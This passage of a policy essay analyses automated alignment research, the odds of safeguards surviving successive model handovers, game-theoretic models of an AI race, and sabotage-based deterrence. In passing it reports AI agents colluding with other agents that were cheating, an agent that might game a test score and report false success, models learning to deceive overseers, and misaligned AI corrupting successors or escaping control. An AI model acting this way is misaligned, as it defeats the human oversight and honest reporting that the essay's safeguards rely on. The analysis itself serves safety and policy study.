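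None of this proves that automated alignment research must fail. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would help show how serious the problem is. In one, an agent would hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a team of people and AI assistants would try to find them. A company that wants to rely on automated alignment research could publish how many errors its reviewers missed.

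### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can only train a model on situations they have thought of or collected, so alignment training has to generalise to others. Two publications from Anthropic give different impressions of how well it does. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The model also behaved better after training on stories about AIs that act well, or on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's explanation of how Claude should act and why.

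Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, because it improved the model's score on the test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to give advice about other people's dilemmas seems to have taught it something more general.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

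The two claims are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show that some methods can carry over to very different situations, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice. Kutasov and colleagues base their claim on experiments. Lindsey's is a broad judgement in a document about research priorities, but it comes from a team that could observe the models closely and had seven months' more experience. Together, the claims suggest that good generalisation is possible but that developers cannot yet count on it.

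Both publications are also about how one model behaves in different situations. A recursion would need a method that keeps working on new and more capable models, and neither publication shows whether one would. The failure of direct training is a warning especially for automated research, because an agent told to raise the test score could have chosen the direct method and reported success. Finding the failure required someone to doubt the score enough to run a separate audit.

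### Ten handovers

Like Chan and colleagues, Ord worries that a misaligned AI could corrupt its successors, and he warns that it could do so deliberately. Bigger jumps between models would also give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived.

If each handover from one generation to the next has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 60%. For all ten to have a 95% chance of succeeding, each handover would need about a 99.5% chance.

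The calculation assumes that the handovers are independent and that the odds stay the same throughout. Real handovers would probably share causes of success and failure. In the most extreme case, every generation would use the same method, which would either work all ten times or fail all ten times. If that method had a 95% chance of being sound, the chance of ten successes would be 95%. The odds might also improve over successive handovers.

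The odds that safeguards hold could just as easily fall as rise from one generation to the next, because each successor would be harder to understand and the tests would be further out of date. If the odds started at 95% and fell by one percentage point at each handover, the chance of safeguards holding through ten handovers would be about 37%. A small fault might also pass unnoticed through several generations and do damage only when a more capable system could act on it.

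In practice, a company would have to estimate the odds from a safety assessment, and the hidden errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues would tend to make that assessment too optimistic. The shared assumptions that might help ten handovers succeed together could also lead people to overestimate how safe the handovers were.

The calculation also assumes that nobody notices a failure and repairs it. If people caught half the failures in time, the chance of getting through ten handovers would rise from 60% to about 78%. If they caught nine in ten, it would rise to about 95%. Good human checks could therefore help a great deal, but they would have to catch the failures that the safety assessment had missed, which would be the hardest to see.

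### The last piece of human alignment work

Conitzer thinks that fully automated alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because someone has to align the AI that will do the aligning. If people then leave everything to that AI, they will have no further say, even if they aligned it badly. An AI that could simulate human beings perfectly might be an exception, since it could in a sense go on consulting them. Nobody can build such a simulation now, and an imperfect one would depend on what the AI had learned about people, and therefore on the system whose alignment was in doubt.

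It is also unclear what people would be preparing that first system for. Conitzer found that members of the October working group proposed very different conditions for going ahead, apparently because they had different futures in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, which would hack systems and prove theorems but mostly stay inside computers. Others imagined AI that ran factories and robots but reasoned in ways people could still follow.

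In a third future, AI would understand the world in ways people could not grasp, so even an AI that wanted human advice might get little use from it. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may have views on whether to eat or go to the park first, but it can't help with the larger question. Better cybersecurity would help people prepare for the first of these futures but would be nearly useless for the last. Conitzer doubts that people can do their last piece of alignment work well without a better idea of what lies ahead.

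People could automate only part of alignment research, using AI to run experiments, look for faults and suggest new safeguards while making the important judgements themselves. Conitzer thinks some help from highly capable AI is a good idea. If a recursion is going to start anyway, he says, an automated alignment process alongside it is "better than nothing", but relying on it for safety would be a "Hail Mary". His impression is that even enthusiasts for automated alignment research do not feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

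During an intelligence recursion, people who refused all help from AI would probably fall behind sooner, and automated research might find real solutions. But this only compares a recursion with AI help to one without it, so it gives a company no reason to start one. A reassuring safety assessment could even make matters worse if it led a company to start a recursion when it would otherwise have waited.

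Human review also has to be more than a formality, which is hard when agents produce so many papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could periodically condense what it had learned into a few new studies for people to examine. People would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to work out. They would still have to trust the agent's choice of what to include, unless they could test whether it had left out something important.

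### Precautions for a recursion

The 2025 argument that starting a recursion is ill-advised for now also included advice for a project that went ahead regardless. The advice distinguished controlling one AI from controlling a population of them. Developers can reward a single model's good behaviour and penalise bad, but this might teach it to deceive them better, much as a psychopath might learn to lie better to a parole board. The advice was therefore to also intervene directly in the model's internal workings. Using both methods throughout development gives reasonable but imperfect control.

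A population of AI systems doing AI research would need several safeguards at once. Developers would limit the systems' ability to hack, keep them focused on immediate tasks, and train them to be honest and to defer to people. They would also cut the data centre's outside connections and restrict the systems' information about their own situation. Monitors would look for signs of deception, and forecasting systems would estimate whether the safeguards were likely to fail after the next advance. The AI systems would also inspect one another's code and data. All these measures would have to change as quickly as the population did, so AI would need to do much of the research on improving them.

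The July incident supports the advice to use several safeguards together, because OpenAI found that isolation was not enough by itself. It also casts some doubt on having AI systems inspect one another, because many of the OpenAI agents that discovered others cheating helped them. Different models with different training might make better inspectors, though they could still share blind spots.

Thorough human review is the last safeguard in the 2025 plan, but it would slow a project down. Testing safeguards uses compute that could otherwise go into building the next model, and having people read the work slows AI researchers to human speed. A project that kept people properly involved would lose much of the advantage that had made a recursion tempting, while a rival that left them out would keep it.

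## Why two rivals might both start: Vincent Conitzer's game

A government might accept careful human review if it knew its rivals were accepting it too. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer reduces the problem to a game in which two players each decide whether to start a recursion. At the October 2026 event where the working group met, some people called the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma and others said this was a mistake. In Conitzer's game, either side can be right, depending on how large the risk is and whether a second recursion adds to it.

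### The payoffs

A side that starts a recursion gains 1 unit, which could stand for wealth, security or power. Every recursion does expected damage r to each side, whoever started it. Expected damage is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, so if a recursion had a 15% chance of doing each side harm ten times the size of the starter's gain, r would be 1.5. A side that holds back gains nothing from its rival's recursion but still suffers the damage.

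Suppose for now that two recursions do twice as much damage as one:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| **A holds back** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. Comparing A's payoffs in the two rows of each column shows its best choice. If B starts, A gets 1 − 2r by starting and −r by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 1 − r by starting and 0 by holding back. In both cases, starting changes A's payoff by 1 − r, so A should start if r is below 1 and hold back if r is above 1. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy because it is A's best choice whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs and should make the same choice.

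### When the risks add up

Each side compares its gain of 1 with the damage that its own recursion would do to it, and ignores the equal damage to its rival. If both start, each suffers 2r. Both are then better off than if neither had started only if r is below 1/2. Conitzer gives an example from each of the three ranges:

| r | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
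| 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4 for the starter, −1/4 for the other | 0 | Both start and are better off |
| 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4 for the starter, −3/4 for the other | 0 | Both start and are worse off |
| 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | 0 | Neither starts |

The middle case is a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two mathematicians at the research organisation RAND devised this game in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both are worse off than if they had kept quiet.

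At r = 3/2, the side that starts a recursion loses more than it gains, so a government that understood this would hold back even if its rival had already begun. Conitzer says that most people at the October event would put r much higher. If they are right and the risks do add up, they need a way to convince governments that r is that high more than they need a treaty.

### When a second recursion adds no risk

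Adding the risks makes sense if the two recursions would fail independently. The 2025 comparison of an AI race to Russian roulette relied on nearly the same assumption. But the recursions might fail for the same reason. Perhaps either every recursion built with today's methods would escape control or none would, in which case one recursion would be as dangerous as two.

Conitzer treats this as the opposite extreme. If both sides start, each gets 1 − r, and the other payoffs stay the same. Whenever r is below 1, both sides start and both are better off. At r = 3/4, for example, each ends up with 1/4. This is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a side that joins in does no extra harm to its rival.

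Above 1, neither side has a dominant strategy. These are the payoffs for r = 3/2:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A holds back** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A should too, because a payoff of 0 is better than −1/2. If B starts, A should also start, because A will suffer the damage either way and starting at least brings the gain. Both starting and neither starting are therefore stable: neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. This is a Stag Hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases rabbits gets nothing.

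Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the extremes. If a second recursion added half as much damage as the first, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2. If r is above 2, neither side should start.

The Stag Hunt has a good outcome, but rivals may not be able to reach it. If B is certain to start, r cancels out and A gains exactly 1 by joining in, whether r is 3/2 or 3,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) bases a much more pessimistic theory on this cancellation. In Tan's model, a race is already under way and the winner takes nearly everything. Neither a bigger shared catastrophe nor smaller disasters along the way would then deter either side. Abraham and colleagues find that a large enough risk makes restraint stable, but as Tan points out, they let countries choose before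 the race begins. Whether the risk deters anyone may therefore depend on whether rivals consider it before they start racing.

### The flammable house

Conitzer explains the game with a story about two tenants who both like candles and live in separate halves of the same house. The builders cut corners and may have used extremely flammable materials. If they did, a single candle in either half will burn down the whole house. The risk is large enough that a tenant who lived there alone would never light a candle.

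If your neighbour is going to light candles anyway, leaving yours unlit won't save your belongings, so you may as well enjoy your candles. It is therefore stable for both tenants to light candles, although Conitzer calls the situation crazy. Surely it would be natural for neither to light any.

Conitzer's best explanation for how they could end up there is habit. The tenants used to light tiny candles that gave off little heat, and nothing happened. When the shops later had only very large candles, each tenant still expected the other to light them. AI companies have similarly got used to everyone pressing ahead with weaker systems, and may expect the same with a recursion. Conitzer thinks people in both situations should be able to agree on the safer choice.

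The tenants know what might go wrong, but Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks of a recursion well enough to call it safe. The story also assumes that the tenants themselves will escape the fire.

### Enforcement or assurance

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, trust isn't enough to keep both sides from starting. At r = 3/4, a side certain that its rival would hold back would still gain 1/4 by starting. An agreement would have to penalize anyone who started by more than 1/4, or more generally by more than 1 − r.

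In a Stag Hunt, neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. Each needs assurance, for example from inspections, that its rival is holding back, but it doesn't need certainty. With r at 3/2 and no added risk from a second recursion, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will. The general threshold is 1/r, so the two sides need less trust in each other if both believe a recursion is more dangerous. At r = 10, a chance of just over 10% would be enough.

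Some of what AI companies say sounds more like a Stag Hunt. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). By September, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the companies seemed to see a slowdown as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. If assurance would be enough, they are in a Stag Hunt. But a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma could also sincerely call for a joint pause and then break it.

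*Racing to Ruin* examines how much trust two firms need to stop racing if each suspects that the other might never stop. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and both outcomes are stable. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Being able to see quickly when a rival stops usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. At moderate trust, better monitoring can therefore make an early stop impossible, and improving it further can make an early stop possible again.

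### Knowing too much about a rival

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives another reason to be careful about information. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing one.

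Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success falls from 1 with no enmity to 0 with full enmity.

Suppose two teams have full enmity, and capability ranges from 0 to 2. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, the formulas give no risk of disaster, because cutting safety is unlikely to change who wins. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because weak teams cut safety to have a better chance of winning. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 42%, because the leader can see when its rival is close behind and gives up safety to stay in front. With a lead of 0.3, for example, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

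Halving the enmity reduces those risks to about 19% and 23%. Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five teams and full enmity, it is 60% even if nobody knows anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust and encouraging teams to merge.

This involves different information from the assurance that rivals need, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Armstrong and colleagues consider information about how capable each team is, and in their model somebody always builds the AI. In a Stag Hunt, the rivals need to know whether the other side has started. But an inspector checking this might also learn that the two sides are close in capability, which could tempt both to cut back on safety. Ideally, inspections would confirm that a rival is holding back while revealing as little as possible about what it could do if it stopped.

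### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. Advocates of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence assume that its first owner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what follows.

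They find three dangers. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might go to war to stop it. Losing control of the AI would be catastrophic, because it is assumed to be able to defeat any army. Loss of control would also be more likely, because such a large advantage would probably require AI to improve very fast. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could end the democracy that an American victory was meant to protect.

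From this, Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals face a "trust dilemma", another name for a Stag Hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does and contradict the text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. For the same reason, they argue that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

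Another example shows how fear of a rival could start a race. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building then looks like the safer choice, even though it might destroy humanity. But if the United States became convinced that the chance of China going ahead was only 5%, holding back would look safer.

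Katzke and Futerman argue that if the dangers are more than negligible, both states would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and that each would therefore hold back if it expected the other to. That doesn't fully follow, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma both sides also prefer joint restraint, and each still wants to cheat. The game is a Stag Hunt only if the dangers outweigh what a state could gain by going ahead alone, which in Conitzer's game means that r is above 1. That is easier to believe of states that want only to survive, as Katzke and Futerman assume, than of a state that wants to dominate.

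### If losing the race hurts

Conitzer sets the benefit of a rival's recursion at 0 but notes that it could be positive or negative. It would be negative for a state that feared its rival would gain a strategic monopoly. Suppose a rival's recursion lowers the other side's payoff by an extra 1/2 and a second recursion still adds no risk. The extra loss doesn't change what either side should do, since neither can prevent it by starting. At r = 3/4, both sides still start, but each ends up with −1/4 instead of 1/4. The game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1.

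Abraham and colleagues get a similar result in a model where only one country can be first. A country that speeds up alone improves its odds, but if both speed up, the odds return to 50–50 and they have taken on the risk for nothing. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the benefit of speeding up alone is larger than the risk, and a Stag Hunt if it is smaller.

The level of risk at which the Stag Hunt begins depends only on whether a side would want to start if its rival held back, so it is the same however bad it is to lose. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, reaches this conclusion with different payoffs. The Stag Hunt begins at a 10% chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

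### Unequal rivals who disagree

Real rivals would not have identical payoffs. Suppose A would gain 2 from a recursion, B would gain only 1, and r is 3/2. A should start whatever B does. If the two risks add together, B should still hold back, and it suffers the damage from A's recursion without any gain. If a second recursion adds no risk, B should start too, and it ends up with −1/2. Assurance can't help B, because A really is going to start.

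A disagreement about the danger has the same effect. If A believes that r is 1/2 while B believes that it is 3/2, A will start, and B may follow even though it expects both to regret it. Both sides will hold off only if each believes that r is above 1 and that the other believes this too.

The gap between the rivals also matters. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leading country and one behind it. A country can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or "pause" to make its AI as safe as possible, which slows it down but doesn't rule out winning. A leader might win 73% of the time if both made the same choice, with the whole prize going to the winner and a catastrophe as bad as a safe victory is good. With moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formulas then have the leader pausing and the other country racing. The leader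 has more to lose from a catastrophe. The country behind needs the extra speed to have a good chance, and would pause only if a catastrophe were about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

People who are behind also seem to take more risks in experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants, playing in pairs, repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. They chose it more often after their opponent had just done so and when they were behind, although the effect of being behind was less consistent.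 These last two results come from analyses not planned in advance. The experiment also doesn't directly test Conitzer's game, because the risk fell only on the player who took it. Still, it suggests that rivals may respond more to each other than to the size of r.

### Going slowly

Conitzer acknowledges that there may be no single decision to start a recursion. AI could take over research gradually, and many attempts at a recursion would fail. But governments could create a clear decision by defining a red line, which would also give rivals something definite to check.

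If the two countries face this choice repeatedly, each can threaten to race if the other does. Abraham and colleagues show that this threat can keep both at a normal pace as long as the decisive breakthrough seems unlikely to come soon and steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime. When the breakthrough looks close, the threat deters much less, because the race may be over before either country can carry it out. An agreement would therefore be weakest when a recursion became possible.

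Companies and states can also slow down without stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the model, disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms can therefore keep improving their AI without risk by staying level with safety research. Conitzer's game leaves out this option because its players can only start or hold back.

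When the danger of getting ahead is low, both firms race. When it is moderate, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, as in a Stag Hunt. In one example, a leader facing a rival that never slowed down earned 0.3396 by slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 by continuing to race, so it had a small incentive to keep racing. When the danger is high, keeping pace is stable and constant racing is not. This differs from Tan's result because a leader that slows down makes disaster less likely for a while, even if its rival keeps racing.

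It can also become too late to slow down. If the leader is already too far ahead of safety research, it would lose so much by waiting for the research to catch up that it keeps racing. Secrecy makes restraint harder too. When the danger is moderate, firms can keep to a safe pace only if each finds out soon enough that the other has sped up. A firm that watched only its rival's public releases could find out months late.

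## Deterrence by sabotage: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments can also try to stop a rival's recursion, and Hendrycks and colleagues base their answer to the race on this option. A recursion would threaten other states whether its owner lost control of the AI or kept it, so those states have reason to disable the project early. A government that expects sabotage has much less reason to start.

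"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. MAIM depends on governments believing that their rivals would notice a recursion, be willing to attack it and manage to stop it. It doesn't require anyone to solve alignment, and its simplest form needs no treaty.

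Some critics couldn't tell whether the paper was predicting this standoff or recommending it. It does both, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage anyway and want governments to make the threats more predictable. They deny that they are calling for an attack.

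### From spying to strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder. A state would start with espionage to find out what its rival is building. It could then turn to covert sabotage, which sets the project back without the rival knowing why, and after that to cyberattacks that the rival would notice. Physical strikes on data centres are higher up, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI, are at the top. Escalating one step at a time gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether milder measures have worked.

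The threat is plausible because the most capable AI currently needs huge data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, note that these hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and are too large and too hot to put underground easily. Burying one would take years longer and be very expensive, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. Rivals could also interfere during construction. Security at most AI companies is lax, and advanced chips come from a few firms, whose supply a powerful state could cut off for months or years. A country could try to fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in the AI race.

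In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, RAND's Michael Mazarr argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues have fewer targets in mind, because they want to disable one dangerous project, not a whole industry. But a company that lost its main data centre could move the work to another, so the list of targets might grow after the first attack.

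Even cutting the power might not stop a data centre quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how American authorities could shut down an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. A foreign government would not face the legal delays that the paper describes, but backup generators could also keep its target running.

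### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To devastate the attacker's country | To disable an AI project before it succeeds |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards dangerous AI, which may be gradual |
| What rivals can see | Incoming missiles and, usually, who fired them | Buildings and chips, but much less of the research |
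| How reliably the response works | Devastation is almost certain | The project may recover |
| What responding costs | The war has already begun | The response could start a war |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, such as clear visibility and a retaliatory force that survives the first strike. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are in doubt.

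The surviving force matters most. Tan shows why with a formula for how valuable a prize must be to make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

I is the cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is small and π is one half, the prize has to be worth as much as the damage for the strike to be worthwhile. If π is only 10%, it has to be worth nine times as much. A country whose weapons would survive an attack is therefore fairly safe, and more destructive weapons make it safer. Tan argues that a race to build general-purpose AI has no equivalent deterrent, because the loser would be too weak to retaliate against a winner that had kept control of its AI.

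MAIM is meant to avoid this by having states attack earlier, while the rival is still vulnerable. Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Cold War peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike was futile, whereas under MAIM both sides stay ready to carry one out.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two are different, but think critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. Their own comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which are meant to prevent a weapon, not to respond to an attack. They also say that sabotage can deter a project even if the victim never finds out who was responsible, since the risk of losing the project is the same. They are right about the risk, but an unexplained failure may look like an accident, and the lower steps of the ladder can't persuade the victim to stop if it doesn't recognise them as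 warnings.

### Months or weeks

The standoff would be stable only if states knew what would provoke an attack and could detect a recursion early enough to respond. They would also need an attack that works in time and a way to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. All of this gets harder as recursion gets faster.

Suppose intelligence analysts need six weeks to confirm that a recursion has begun, their government needs two more to agree on a response and warn the rival, and an attack takes another two to have much effect. The government would have more than six months to spare if the recursion took nine months to produce superintelligence, but if it took six weeks, it would be over by the time the analysts were sure it had begun. These figures are invented, but a real government would face some version of each delay.

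**Thresholds.** Hendrycks and Khoja name recursion itself as a red line. If a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering the next generation with full autonomy, they write, "disruption would clearly be warranted". In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development, doubts that anyone could identify the moment when a state crossed this line. Automation increases gradually, and a company can always take one more small step. An outsider would also struggle to tell whether the people who approve an AI's research still make real decisions.

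Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threshold can deter without being exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has wanted to find out how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives a similar example. No one has defined exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

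Rivals could use talks and minor sabotage to clarify a vague threshold during a recursion that took months, but if it took weeks, each side would have to understand the threshold beforehand. In that case, governments might need to set it earlier, perhaps when a company could start a recursion but had not yet done so. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier thresholds, but say states would need transparency to enforce them. Abecassis wants thresholds based on the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which would be easier to see but would also hold back useful AI.

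**Visibility.** Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways a state could misread a rival. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, mistake a national cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that made them far more useful. China's DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold also points out that a state has to watch many laboratories at once, and that spying can itself cause a crisis, especially if the spies might also be stealing the technology.

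Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these problems come with any race to superintelligence. States would spy on one another and misread what they found even without MAIM. This is a fair point about where the danger comes from, but a policy of sabotaging threatening projects would make each false alarm more harmful.

A recursion that lasted months would leave more signs, and analysts would have time to correct a first impression. Weeks might not be enough, even with inside access. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and still gave a wide range for how much progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to answer a harder question with less access, although it could steal documents that a company would not show METR.

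**An attack that works in time.** Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. The growth models do not settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how far generation times could fall. Over several months, a state could try the mildest measures first and see whether the rival backed down. In the most frightening case, where it had only a few weeks, it might have to skip straight to the most destructive ones.

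The same chips can answer customers' questions or run AI systems that do research, and a company can switch between the two without any visible change from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI-assisted inspections to identify dangerous projects, so that states do not attack data centres that only serve consumers. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people.

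A threat of sabotage is supposed to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't make a precise threat about activity it can't yet monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to start with ordinary espionage and cyberattacks and to develop into agreed verification. That is a plausible starting point, but states would be most likely to attack the wrong target in this early period. Inspectors could help during a recursion that took months if they already had access. To catch one that took weeks, they would probably have to be in the data centre when it began.

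### If sabotage only causes delay

A company that loses part of a training run can resume from an earlier saved version, and it can replace damaged equipment. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, which simulate a future crisis, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects and both continued more slowly. Abecassis had not yet encountered an exercise in which sabotage, even by physical strikes, halted AI development. These exercises depend on their designers' assumptions, so they are weak evidence about a real attack.

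In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* (thezvi), Mowshowitz is not sure that sabotage would delay AI development by even a few months, or that such a delay would achieve much. Human saboteurs may become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and checks it for errors. This would be especially true in a recursion, where few people would be left for a foreign government to recruit.

RAND's Iskander Rehman, writing with Mazarr and Karl Mueller, objected in 2025 that even a credible threat might not deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that suffers sabotage loses the same thing, so it may as well try. Adding sabotage to Conitzer's game makes the objection clearer. Suppose r is 3/4 and the rival is holding back, so a side that starts a recursion gains 1/4. Now suppose that sabotage has a chance p of stopping the recursion before it does any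 good or harm, and that a failed project costs its owner c. The expected payoff from starting is:

(1 − p) × 1/4 − p × c

If c is 1/4, starting is worthwhile only if sabotage is less than 50% likely to succeed. If c is zero, starting is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Rehman's objection is, in effect, that c is close to zero.

In practice it would be higher, since the project would have used up a lot of money and expertise. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project even if nobody attacked it. If the state ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also have good evidence of its intentions and could justify stronger measures. But the surest way to raise c is to threaten something other than the AI project. Abecassis warns that this would turn a threat to make a project fail into a threat to punish a country, which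 is much more likely to lead to war.

Delay may be more useful in a recursion than in ordinary AI development, because sabotage that interrupted the work between generations would give people time to examine the latest AI systems. But a government under attack might cut back on safety tests to make up for lost time. Tampering with a model could also make it less safe. Delaney notes that China might hide malicious code in American models, or claim to have done so, to stop the United States from trusting them with military work.

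### The danger of starting a war

The RAND critics' greatest worry was that MAIM would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would study the other's research with near-paranoid intensity, and neither would know when the moment of danger had arrived. Arnold describes how a state could then attack a rival that had done nothing. If the state thinks its rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence, it may expect sabotage and strike first.

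The saboteur also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy as proof that vague threats work. If it deters attacks on the power grid, it could also deter attacks on data centres, and MAIM would then lose one of its milder options.

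Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race, and they hope that agreed steps and regular talks would make attacks on AI projects less likely and less severe. They also deny that threatening sabotage is aggressive, because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor.

This reply is strongest if superintelligence would bring dominance, and some of MAIM's critics doubt that it would. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its command systems off the internet. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single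 moment at which one country could overpower the rest.

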